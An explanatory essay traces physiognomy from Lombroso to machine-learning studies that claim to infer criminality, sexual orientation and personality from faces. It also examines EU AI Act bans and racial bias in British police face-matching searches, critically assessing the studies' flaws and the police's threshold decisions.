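Undark's *Facing Facts* (2017) traces the idea to ancient Mesopotamia. Cesare Lombroso, an Italian doctor, gave it a scientific form in the 1870s. Little (2019) recounts that he made what he considered a great discovery while examining the body of Giuseppe Villella, who had gone to prison for theft and arson. A hollow at the back of Villella's skull reminded him of "inferior races" and of apes, rodents and birds, according to EPFL's *Italian school of criminology*. Lombroso concluded that some people were born criminals, with the bodies and urges of an earlier stage of evolution. He looked for signs of this in the jaw, the forehead and the ears.

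The theory depended on a ranking of races from the start, because Lombroso could call a skull primitive only by comparing it with people he already considered primitive. It may also have reflected northern Italians' racism towards southerners. Some people dispute that Villella was a criminal and blame this racism for the label.

In the late 1870s Francis Galton, the English scientist who coined the word "eugenics", exposed portraits of several convicts on a single photographic plate, so that any shared features would stand out and the rest would blur. The combined face looked more respectable than the individual men. Galton later used the method on Jewish schoolboys to look for a racial type. Genetic Literacy Project's *Resurrection of phrenology?* (2020) points out that neither he nor Lombroso found facial features that predisposed anyone to crime.

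Bodily measurements also served colonial governments. *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) gives the example of zoologists at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, who measured 133 "coloured" men in 1937. Such work contributed to the apartheid state treating these men's community as a separate race.

### Wu and Zhang's ID photographs

In November 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang, of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, posted a paper called *Automated Inference on Criminality Using Face Images* (Wu and Zhang 2016). They had collected ID photographs of 1,856 Chinese men aged 18 to 55 with no facial hair or scars. They took 1,126 pictures of "non-criminals" from the web, among them waiters, lorry drivers, lawyers and professors. The other 730 pictures showed men they classed as criminals. The police had published 330 of these in notices about wanted suspects, and a city police department supplied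 the rest in confidence. Wu and Zhang count 235 violent and 536 non-violent offenders, a total of 771 rather than 730, and do not explain the difference.

Wu and Zhang cropped each picture to the face and upper neck, shrank it to 80 by 80 pixels, converted it to greyscale and evened out the lighting. They then trained four kinds of classifier on nine tenths of the pictures and tested them on the remaining tenth, repeating this until they had used every picture for testing. The best classifier, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 60.7% for a program that labelled every man a non-criminal.

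The two researchers wrote that they had expected to refute physiognomy, but they concluded that software could validly infer criminality from a face. They found that the criminals' upper lips curved more, that the inner corners of their eyes were slightly closer together, and that the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was smaller. They also reported that criminals' faces varied more than non-criminals' faces, and proposed a "law of normality", which says that law-abiding people look more alike.

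To check that the classifiers hadn't memorised a small set of pictures, Wu and Zhang gave the photographs random labels and trained the classifiers again. Accuracy fell to 48%, no better than guessing. This is good evidence against memorising, but it doesn't rule out that the classifiers had learned to recognise where the photographs came from. In the original data, every criminal's picture came from the police and every other picture came from the web. Random labels break the link between label and source as well as any link between label and face, so accuracy would fall either way.

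Calling Bullshit's *Criminal machine learning*, a case study for a university course, suggests that the clue was a faint smile. People choose flattering pictures for company websites, and in Wu and Zhang's six sample photographs the non-criminals smile faintly while the criminals frown. A smile spreads the corners of the mouth and straightens the upper lip, which would account for two of the three facial differences. Wu and Zhang replied that they had controlled for smiles, though not for fainter expressions, and that their Chinese students saw the non-criminals as more relaxed but not as smiling. But a relaxed expression isn't a fixed part of the face either, so they concede much of the point. Nobody has tested the smile explanation on the full set of photographs, because the police pictures are confidential.

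If judges are harsher on men with certain faces, the network may have learned to predict who gets convicted rather than who commits crimes. Wu and Zhang called it "a serious oversight" to have taken convictions at face value. They also had no data on the men's wealth or social class, and guessed that controlling for these would lower the network's accuracy.

Later researchers repeated the mistake. *The Criminality From Face Illusion* (2020) attributes reported accuracies of up to 97% to differences between the pictures of criminals and non-criminals that had nothing to do with crime. According to McGill University, George Mason University researchers admitted in the conclusion of one paper that the two groups had been photographed in different circumstances. The paper has since been retracted because it lacked ethics approval, not because of this flaw.

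### High accuracy and rare traits

Suppose, against all this, that the network really worked as well on the public as it did on the test pictures. Most of the men it flagged would still be innocent, because criminals are rare. Wu and Zhang did this calculation themselves when journalists worried about a machine that was right nine times out of ten. They assumed that 0.36% of people commit crimes, and that the network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of everyone else. For 100,000 men, this gives:

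| | Criminals | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 360 | 99,640 | 100,000 |
| Flagged by the network | 320 | 6,975 | 7,295 |

Only 320 of the 7,295 flagged men, or 4.4%, would be criminals. This share depends heavily on how common criminals are, and would be 40% if one man in 20 were a criminal.

Wu and Zhang offered the result as reassurance and said they strongly opposed any practical use of their method. But the result is reassuring only if the police also do the calculation, since otherwise they might question almost 7,000 innocent men. The Genetic Literacy Project adds that these men would look like people convicted in the past, so a biased justice system would direct suspicion at the same communities again.

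### Wang and Kosinski's dating profiles

A second study, published in 2018 by Wang and Kosinski of Stanford University, drew far more attention. They tried to predict people's sexual orientation from 35,326 photographs in public profiles on an American dating website. Everyone pictured was white, and the researchers took each person's orientation from their profile.

They used an existing face-matching network, VGG-Face, instead of training a new one on these pictures. They then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted from the network's output whether the person was gay or straight.

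The model compared photographs of pairs of people of the same sex, one gay and one straight. Its score was the percentage of pairs in which it rated the gay person as more likely to be gay, so random guessing would score 50%. With one photograph of each person, the model scored 81% for men and 71% for women. With five of each, it scored 91% and 83%. Human judges who saw one photograph of each person scored 61% for men and 54% for women.

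These scores come from pairs in which one person is always gay, and few groups of people are half gay. In an *Author Note*, last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang worked out what the 91% model would do with 1,000 men, of whom 70 are gay:

| Men with the highest scores | Gay | Straight |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Top 30 | 23 | 7 |
| Top 100 | 47 | 53 |

The top 100 would include 47 of the 70 gay men and 53 straight men, whereas a random choice of 100 men would include about seven gay men. This version of the model needs five photographs of each man. With one photograph each, the top 100 would include only about 30 gay men, assuming that the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

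On average, the gay men in Wang and Kosinski's sample had narrower jaws and longer noses than the straight men, and the lesbians had larger jaws than the straight women. A classifier using only the outline of the face scored 75% for men and 63% for women. The researchers linked the differences in face shape to the theory that hormones in the womb influence sexual orientation, since those hormones also affect how the face develops.

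The Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, two American LGBTQ organisations, called the study "junk science". The journal had already accepted the paper, but after the public outcry its editors reviewed it again, including on ethical grounds, according to Undark.

### Make-up, glasses and camera angles

The most detailed reply is *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, by the Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Todorov, who studies first impressions. They argue that the model probably relied on how people present themselves. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men were more likely than straight men to wear glasses and to like how they looked in them. Among men under 31, straight men were 75% more likely to have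 a beard, goatee or moustache.

They then tried to guess women's orientation from the answers alone. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the one who wears eyeshadow is straight, and tossing a coin if both or neither do, is right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, on topics such as lipstick, hair length and outdoor work, raises this to 70%, almost the same as the network's 71% from one photograph. Guessing from height, a real physical difference between the two groups, is right only 51% of the time.

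Camera angle could explain the differences in face shape. A picture taken from below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and one taken from above does the reverse. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues noticed that the nostrils were more visible in the average straight man's face than in the average gay man's, which would happen if straight men tended to hold the camera lower.

VGG-Face's output contains some information about facial expression and head position. Wang and Kosinski argued that it shouldn't be affected by such passing features, because the model was trained to recognise the same person in different pictures. But Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used the output to tell happy faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to pick out every face turned to the right in a set of 576 images.

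Wang and Kosinski also reported that the model worked on Facebook photographs, not only on dating profiles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues reply that people choose their Facebook pictures too. In an earlier experiment, human judges' accuracy at telling gay men from straight men fell from about 58% to 52% when the pictures came from posts by the men's friends. Scientific American's *Can We Read a Person's Character from Facial Images?* describes a similar drop for social class, from 57% with dating photographs to 51.5% with standardised ones.

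The survey shows that presentation could explain the women's result, but it can't show what the network used. The essay also gives no equivalent score for men, for whom the network did better.

### A replication with 25 pixels

John Leuner, a master's student at the University of Pretoria, repeated the study with 20,910 photographs from dating websites. They showed people of several races and from many countries. Leuner also built a model that saw only a heavily blurred picture of five by five pixels. The table shows the scores for one photograph per person:

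| Test | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and Kosinski, neural network | 81% | 71% |
| Leuner, neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Leuner, shape of the face only | 62% | 72% |
| Leuner, five by five pixels | 63% | 72% |
| Wang and Kosinski, human judges | 61% | 54% |

The prediction held up in a new set of pictures, although men were now harder to classify than women. But the blurred pictures worked as well as the measurements of face shape, even though 25 pixels can show only brightness and colour, not details such as the length of a nose. Straight women and gay men had brighter faces on average, which could come from make-up, better lighting, a different phone or the way a website compresses its pictures. Leuner does not rule out a biological cause.

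Other results count against the simplest versions of the grooming explanation. When Leuner balanced the groups so that half of the gay men and half of the straight men had facial hair, the network still scored about 67%. Balancing the groups for glasses gave the same result. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation. Leuner also tested pairs of portraits in which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had changed their own make-up, glasses and camera angle. The models gave both pictures of each person the same label, but this test included only three people.

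Leuner's results gave less support to the hormone explanation. The outline of the face had been one of the most useful features in the original study, and Wang and Kosinski relied on it because people can't easily change it. In Leuner's pictures it was among the least useful. A difference caused by hormones ought to appear in both sets of pictures, unless it is specific to white Americans.

Kosinski and Wang count both Leuner's thesis and a later paper in the same journal as successful replications. The later paper's title, *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), attributes the result to presentation.

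### Kosinski's warning

Kosinski and Wang say they wanted to warn gay people that companies and governments could use ordinary software to predict sexuality from faces, and that they never meant to build a "gaydar". They say they were "terrified" to find that it worked. They add that the danger is the same if the model relies entirely on grooming, since many people make grooming choices without thinking about them.

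This is a good reply to critics who thought that the problem disappeared if make-up explained the results. The warning holds as long as a model can predict orientation from the photographs people post, whether or not orientation shows in the bones of the face. When Leuner wrote, at least eight countries punished homosexual acts with death, and a person identified by the police is in the same danger whether the model used their hairstyle or their jaw.

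The cause still affects how widely the warning applies. If the model relies on self-presentation, it may work on dating profiles but fail on passport photographs or surveillance footage. Todorov also objects that talking about such software could encourage repressive governments to try it, whether or not it works.

The two researchers' claims also went beyond a warning. According to *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, they wrote that their "findings advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". In a later note, they wrote that the study "is not about sexual orientation or its origins", but also argued that modern science supports the physiognomists' main claim, that faces display character to some extent. Predictions from self-chosen photographs can't establish that claim. In *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*,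 Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make a related criticism of research that treats a social signal as a physical measurement.

### The "Photo Big Five"

The idea has recently returned in economics. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used software to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The scores predicted the rank of people's business schools, their pay, their seniority and how often they changed jobs. In the 2026 version, Guenzel and colleagues report that the scores predicted careers about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did.

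The software came from a 2020 paper in *Scientific Reports* and was trained on volunteers' photographs and their answers to a personality questionnaire. Its scores had an average correlation of 0.24 with those answers, so they accounted for only about 6% of the differences between people. A "conscientiousness" score therefore mostly measures something other than conscientiousness as the questionnaire records it.

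A face might predict pay because it reflects personality, or because it affects a career regardless of personality. Guenzel and Kogan suggest several links between face and personality, including genes, hormones and the way other people treat someone with a certain face, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?*. Todorov writes in Chicago Booth's *Why Reading Faces Is a Dangerous Game* that chief executives who look competent tend to be paid more, though they aren't necessarily better at their jobs. If employers favour certain faces, software that has learned this preference will predict salaries well, and a company that used it to hire would repeat the favouritism.

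*AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), on the popular economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper impressive. But critics had already included the 2020 software in a list of about two dozen papers they considered junk science "laundered" through machine learning, according to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*.

The economists seem to have become more cautious. The summary that Marginal Revolution quoted in February 2025 called the measure "suitable for wide adoption in academic research and hiring processes", though it also raised ethical concerns. The 2026 summary presents the method as a research tool and no longer recommends it for hiring. It warns that employers' growing use of the method threatens individual autonomy and could lead to statistical discrimination, which means judging people by the average of a group they resemble.

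### Emotion scores and job interviews

Software that scores emotions starts from visible expressions such as smiles, but it also assigns them a meaning, which may differ between groups. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), the business researcher Lauren Rhue tested products from Face++ and Microsoft on official photographs of about 400 professional basketball players. Face++ scored Black players as angrier than white players who smiled just as much. Microsoft's product scored Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this gap disappeared as the smiles grew wider.

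Nobody knows what the players felt when they were photographed, so Rhue could measure the gap between the groups but could not count the errors. Both complaints about facial analysis therefore apply here. Even if a developer adjusted the scores until the two groups had the same average, the product might still be wrong about what any particular player felt.

A biased emotion score can keep someone from getting a job if an employer uses it to choose between applicants. Guenzel and colleagues note in a presentation that HireVue, an American company that sells software for video interviews, once claimed its assessments gave "excellent insight" into social intelligence and personality. The assessments were based partly on applicants' facial movements. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about the practice. HireVue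 announced in January 2021 that it had dropped facial analysis, saying that it added little to what the software could learn from applicants' words, which the company continued to score.

### What the EU prohibits

The European Union has gone further than asking companies to withdraw such products. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of its AI Act has banned eight practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Stevens & Bolton, a law firm. Three of the bans apply to predictions like the ones above:

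| Practice | What Article 5 bans | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Crime prediction | Assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime |
| Emotion inference | Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Medical or safety reasons |
| Biometric categorisation | Using biometric data, such as a face, to infer an individual's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data, and categorising such data in law enforcement |

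The EU's AI Act bars companies from selling a version of Wang and Kosinski's model in the EU to infer who is gay. It also bars police from using Wu and Zhang's classifier to predict which men are likely to offend from their faces alone. The Act exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, so it wouldn't stop a European university from repeating either study.

The bans leave large gaps. The ban on software that infers emotions covers only work and education, so a shop may not use it on staff but may use it on customers. The exception for law enforcement is also wide, given how much harm the police can do with a category such as race. The list of traits in the third row omits personality and gender. A recruiter who scored applicants' conscientiousness from their LinkedIn photographs would therefore not break that rule, although the Act classes recruitment software as "high-risk"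 and sets conditions for it.

The European Commission tried to clarify what the bans cover in its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines state that a system outside the bans may still be illegal under other laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation. That regulation gives special protection to data about a person's sexual orientation, and a guess about orientation from a photograph can count as such data even if it is wrong.

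## False matches in British police searches

Testers can count the mistakes that face matching software makes because a match is either right or wrong, unlike a guess about someone's character. British police use such software to compare pictures of suspects with about 19 million photographs of people they have detained. In a test that the government published in December 2025, at one setting, the software wrongly returned a match in 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the set of photographs searched, compared with 0.1% for white women. Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. They made the software stricter, then reversed the change a month later because the stricter setting gave investigators fewer leads.

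### NIST's tests of matching software

For its December 2019 study, NIST ran 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people through 189 algorithms from 99 developers. The photographs came from four US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

The best-known result is that false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black people as for white people. Privacy SOS, a civil liberties website, points out that this result comes from one-to-one comparisons. On the immigration photographs, people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia had the most false positives and people from Eastern Europe the fewest, though several Chinese algorithms had low rates for East Asians. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest rates. Women had more false positives than men, but this gap was smaller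 than the gap between racial groups.

Searches of a whole gallery usually had the same gaps in false positives between groups, but NIST could detect no difference for some of the most accurate identification algorithms. When police forces buy a biased product, the bias is therefore not simply a limit of the technology.

The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* argues that false positive rates can be many times higher for one group than another and still be low for both. Only four of the 116 algorithms that NIST tested on mugshots had a false positive rate above 1% for any group. In one example, the rate was 0.01% for white men, 0.025% for Black men and 0.1% for Black women. At a rate of 0.1%, a phone would wrongly unlock for one stranger in 1,000, which is still fairly secure.

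The argument is weaker for police searches, because each search compares one face with many others. Suppose a police gallery holds 30,000 photographs of white men and 30,000 of Black women. At the rates in the association's example, a white man's picture would falsely match about three of the white men, and a Black woman's picture would falsely match about 30 of the Black women. The police can set a much higher threshold to avoid this, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

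NIST keeps testing new algorithms. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, September 2026) reported that the top algorithms in NIST's one-to-one rankings had changed but the gaps between demographic groups remained.

### The Police National Database

After two schoolgirls were murdered in 2002, an inquiry recommended a national system for sharing information held by local police forces. The British government then created the Police National Database, which went live in 2011. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the ministry added face searches in 2013 and upgraded them in 2021 with an algorithm from Cognitec, a German company. All 43 police forces in England and Wales contribute data, as do the forces of Scotland and Northern Ireland and the National Crime Agency. Together they run about 25,000 face searches a month.

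An investigator usually starts with a picture from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The software compares this probe image with custody photographs, which police take when they detain someone, and returns those that score above the threshold. A trained operator looks through them and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer. The police call this a retrospective search, to distinguish it from live face recognition, in which cameras scan people as they walk past.

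Police photograph people on arrest, so the gallery includes people who have not been convicted. The High Court ruled in 2012 that police could not keep unconvicted people's photographs indefinitely, but forces still hold many of them. Computer Weekly reports that Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, estimated that the database illegally holds "hundreds of thousands" of photographs, while Fraser Sampson, a former commissioner for England and Wales, thought the number was probably several million.

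The complaint that police keep photographs they should have deleted is separate from the complaint about unequal error rates. A search can falsely match only people whose photographs are in the gallery, so an innocent person whose photograph should have been deleted runs a risk that innocent people outside the gallery do not. A more accurate algorithm would reduce that risk but would not give the police a better reason to keep the photograph.

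### The National Physical Laboratory's test

The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, to test the Cognitec algorithm. The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, recruited from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. Some pictures resembled police mugshots, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots taken indoors and outdoors. London's Metropolitan Police supplied about 180,000 custody photographs for the gallery, roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men.

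The laboratory then ran 3,513 searches in which the gallery contained another photograph of the volunteer, which the software should have found, and 3,914 in which the gallery contained no photograph of the volunteer. The false positive identification rate is the share of those 3,914 searches that returned a stranger.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Clear differences between the groups appeared once the laboratory applied a threshold. For people who were not in the gallery, the table converts the rates in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) into the number of searches, out of 1,000, that would return at least one stranger:

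| Person searched for | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0 | 0 | 16 | 84 |
| White women | 0 | 1 | 32 | 149 |
| Asian men | 4 | 53 | 158 | 386 |
| Asian women | 0 | 30 | 209 | 480 |
| Black men | 0 | 4 | 62 | 268 |
| Black women | 12 | 99 | 385 | 716 |
| All white people | 0 | 0.4 | 24 | 116 |
| All Asian people | 2 | 40 | 186 | 437 |
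| All Black people | 6 | 55 | 237 | 510 |

At a match threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black person who was not in the gallery returned a false match 5.5% of the time, compared with 4.0% for an Asian person and 0.04% for a white person. The gap between Black women (9.9%) and Black men (0.4%) was even larger. By age, the rate was 5.2% for people in their twenties and 0.1% for those over 41.

Journalists often quoted the finding that false positives were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women. That ratio is uncertain because there were so few errors on white people. For all white volunteers, the standard error (a measure of how much chance could have moved the result) was as large as the rate itself, which is what would happen if every error came from one volunteer. One more volunteer like that would have roughly halved the ratio between Black and white people. The rate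 for Black women, based on 60 women, is more certain. It probably lies between about 5% and 15%, far above the rate for white women.

A threshold of 0.90 removed false positives for every group, but it also made the software miss people who were in the gallery, including a larger share of some groups than others. It found 99.0% of the Asian men and 83.0% of the Black men. A missed match can let an offender go free and leave the victim's case unsolved, though it does not lead the police to an innocent person.

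The real database has about 100 times as many photographs as the test gallery and is much less balanced, which could widen or narrow the gap. If its photographs follow the arrest figures that the laboratory cites for 2020 to 2022, it has about 190,000 pictures of Black women, six times as many as the test gallery, and 13 million of white men, more than 400 times as many. Because there are more strangers to match by mistake, false positives at a given threshold should be more common than in the test for everyone, and the increase could be greatest for white men.

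### Who appears in the results

A false positive in a retrospective search harms the stranger in the gallery, who may become a suspect, rather than the unidentified person in the probe image. These strangers are mostly of the same sex and ethnicity as the person in the image, so the results also depend on whom the police search for.

The laboratory estimated what would happen if the people in the probe images had the same mix of ethnicity and sex as people under arrest. It used a threshold of 0.70 and counted only the top result in searches for people who were not in the gallery, so every result was wrong:

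| Group | Share of arrests | Share of wrong top results |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

Asian men's share of the false matches was almost four times their share of arrests, and Black women's was about nine times theirs. The exact shares would differ in the real database because the test gallery had equal numbers of people from each group.

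The laboratory also warns that the choice of probe images can affect fairness more than the algorithm's bias does. If officers search for Black suspects more often than the crimes they are investigating justify, even an unbiased algorithm will return too many innocent Black people. There is some evidence of uneven selection in a different kind of search, in which an officer photographs someone and checks the picture on the spot. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people South Wales Police checked this way in 2025, but only about 7% of the local population, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). These figures alone do not prove discrimination, since they do not show why officers stopped each person.

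### A threshold raised and lowered again

Earlier tests had shown signs of the problem. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that in 2022 the Home Office tested the algorithm it had installed the year before. It produced seven times as many correct matches as the previous version, but more false positives for women than for men, and its performance varied between racial groups. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested a different product, from the Japanese company NEC, for two other forces. According to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*, false positives rose at low thresholds and disproportionately affected Black people.

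In September 2024, police chiefs learned that the laboratory had found the Cognitec algorithm more likely to return false matches for pictures of women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold for matches, which greatly reduced the bias by race, age and sex. The share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads", and the council reversed its decision the following month. In its documents, the council acknowledged the reduction in bias but described a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

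The forces had lost three quarters of their results. At the current rate of searching, that would mean about 10,500 fewer searches a month returning a potential match. No one would have expected such a fall from the laboratory's figures. On its photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of true matches found only slightly, from 99.0% to 97.4%, and cut false positives from 27 per 1,000 searches to two.

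The difference could have two causes. Stills from security cameras are often blurred or taken from above, so even a true match may get a low score and disappear when the threshold rises. That would support the forces' complaint. But many of the lost results may have shown the wrong person, and pursuing them would only have wasted police time. The police chiefs could have checked a sample of the lost results to see how many were correct. Neither they nor the Home Office has published such a check, so the public cannot tell how many offenders the police identify at the lower threshold for each innocent person the searches return.

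The public did not learn of the bias until December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, had heard about it only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

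### The Home Office's defence

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold they now use. The Home Office reports that, at the setting the police use, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's test, it reached 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or below. If the Home Office is quoting that test, the police are using a setting at which the gaps between groups are large.

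The 99% figure also covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. Suppose the police search for 1,000 Black women at a threshold of 0.80, and half of them are in the gallery. The software will find 497 of those 500, which is over 99%. It will also return a stranger for about 50 of the other 500. So about one in 11 of the searches that return anything will have failed to find the right woman. For white women, the figure would be about one in 1,000. The software can meet the Home Office's standard for both groups and still give much less reliable results for Black women.

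The Home Office relies mainly on human review. Police treat a match as intelligence that can direct an investigation, not as evidence of guilt. A trained operator and an investigating officer must both examine the pictures, and officers must corroborate a match before acting on it. After the test, the police reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

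Human operators can prevent misidentifications by rejecting the software's wrong results, so its error rates alone don't show how many suspects police misidentified. Wilding and Boffey suggest the number could be in the thousands, because police ran more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024. But nobody knows how often operators reject wrong results, and the laboratory did not test the operators. Their task is harder than comparing two random faces, because the software has already picked out the strangers who look most like the suspect.

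Pete Fussey, a criminologist who had reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, questioned whether it was useful only if the police accepted racial and gender bias. "Convenience is a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights," he told the two journalists. The association of elected police and crime commissioners, who oversee the police, responded to the test in a statement (APCC, 2025). Its leads on forensics and race equality, with colleagues, concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards. According to *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), they knew of no case in which the technology had harmed anybody, but thought this was "more by luck than design".

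### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from face searches of the database. On 7 January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. They suspected him of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he had never visited. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that he first assumed the officers wanted footage from his video doorbell.

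According to case documents reported by Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Thames Valley Police had used face matching software to compare footage of the burglar with custody photographs. Officers from the local force, Hampshire, handcuffed Choudhury and held him for almost ten hours until Thames Valley officers came to question him. They released him at two in the morning without charge. According to the BBC's *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, Choudhury thought the burglar was obviously younger and from a different Asian background, and said officers had laughed about how little the two men looked alike.

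The police had his photograph because they had also arrested him by mistake in 2021, after someone assaulted him on a night out in Portsmouth, as LADbible reporter Slavin explains. If they had deleted the photograph, the software could not have matched him.

Thames Valley Police apologised but denied that racial profiling had influenced the arrest. Choudhury is claiming damages. His case shows that human review can fail. Someone had to compare the two faces and decide that they belonged to the same man, and the police then arrested him at home before checking whether he had been at work during the burglary. The case can't show that the algorithm's bias caused the mistake, because the software also wrongly matches white people, though less often. American police had made similar arrests for several years.

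### What the inspectors found

The police inspectorate published its report on retrospective searches on 11 November 2026. Some investigators had not known that a match was "intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny, which summarises the Guardian's coverage. Some made too few further enquiries before acting on a match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on the results that they took inappropriate action. Users had also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. The inspectors confirmed that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted.

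The inspectors found that officers' checks on search results were sometimes missing or poor, which weakens the Home Office's main defence against the evidence of bias, that trained officers check every result. The report does not give a rate of wrongful arrests, and the inspectors describe the worst failures as few. But police don't always log their searches, so a person may become a suspect without any record of why, and some mistakes would be hard to trace.

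The police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software. Only 14% of searches returned one under the stricter threshold of 2024, so the police have almost certainly not gone back to that threshold, although the newer figure may include searches of other databases.

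In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to check images against the database before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Doing so could solve crimes that police would otherwise have given up on. It would also return more innocent people as matches, and the later inspection found that some officers did not understand what a match meant.

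Ben Russell, who leads on face recognition for the police chiefs, replied that the police were committed to using retrospective searches responsibly. He was pleased that the inspectors had recognised the technology's "exciting possibilities". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, was alarmed that officers treated a measure of similarity as evidence.

The ICO has also been auditing police forces, and in August 2026 it called on those using face recognition to follow its recommendations and manage their data better (Muncaster, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, 2026). By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST, Parliament's science research office. Essex Police voluntarily paused its live cameras before the ICO's audit because it had found possible problems with accuracy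 and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). The police chiefs, by contrast, dropped their stricter threshold within weeks.

### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from the French company Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test with the same volunteers and a gallery of the same size. The lowest score for two photographs of the same person was 3,981, and the highest score for a stranger was 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gave no false positives or missed matches in this test, and therefore no gap in error rates between groups.

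Errors reappeared at lower thresholds, but they were spread more evenly than Cognitec's. The table compares the two products at settings where each had a similar false positive identification rate overall:

| Person searched for | Cognitec, threshold 0.80 | Idemia, threshold 2,212 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| Black | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 3.8% |
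| Black men | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Everyone tested | 2.7% | 2.0% |

At this setting, Idemia's algorithm still found every volunteer who was in the gallery, while Cognitec's missed 1%. The new product would give police fewer false matches and more true ones, and much of the racial gap would disappear. The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. However, Black women still have the highest false match rate, and a test of 60 Black women could easily miss a modest gap.

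In November 2026 the Home Office described the new algorithm as "without bias", which is more than the test can support. The laboratory tested it with clear photographs and a gallery of 180,000. In a gallery of 19 million, some strangers are likely to score above 3,051, and on a blurred still from a security camera some true matches may score below 3,981. The gap between the two sets of scores could then close, and the police would again have to choose between missing suspects and returning strangers. The laboratory notes that police may have to adjust the threshold for poorer pictures. If forces again press for a setting that produces more leads, some of the inequality could return.

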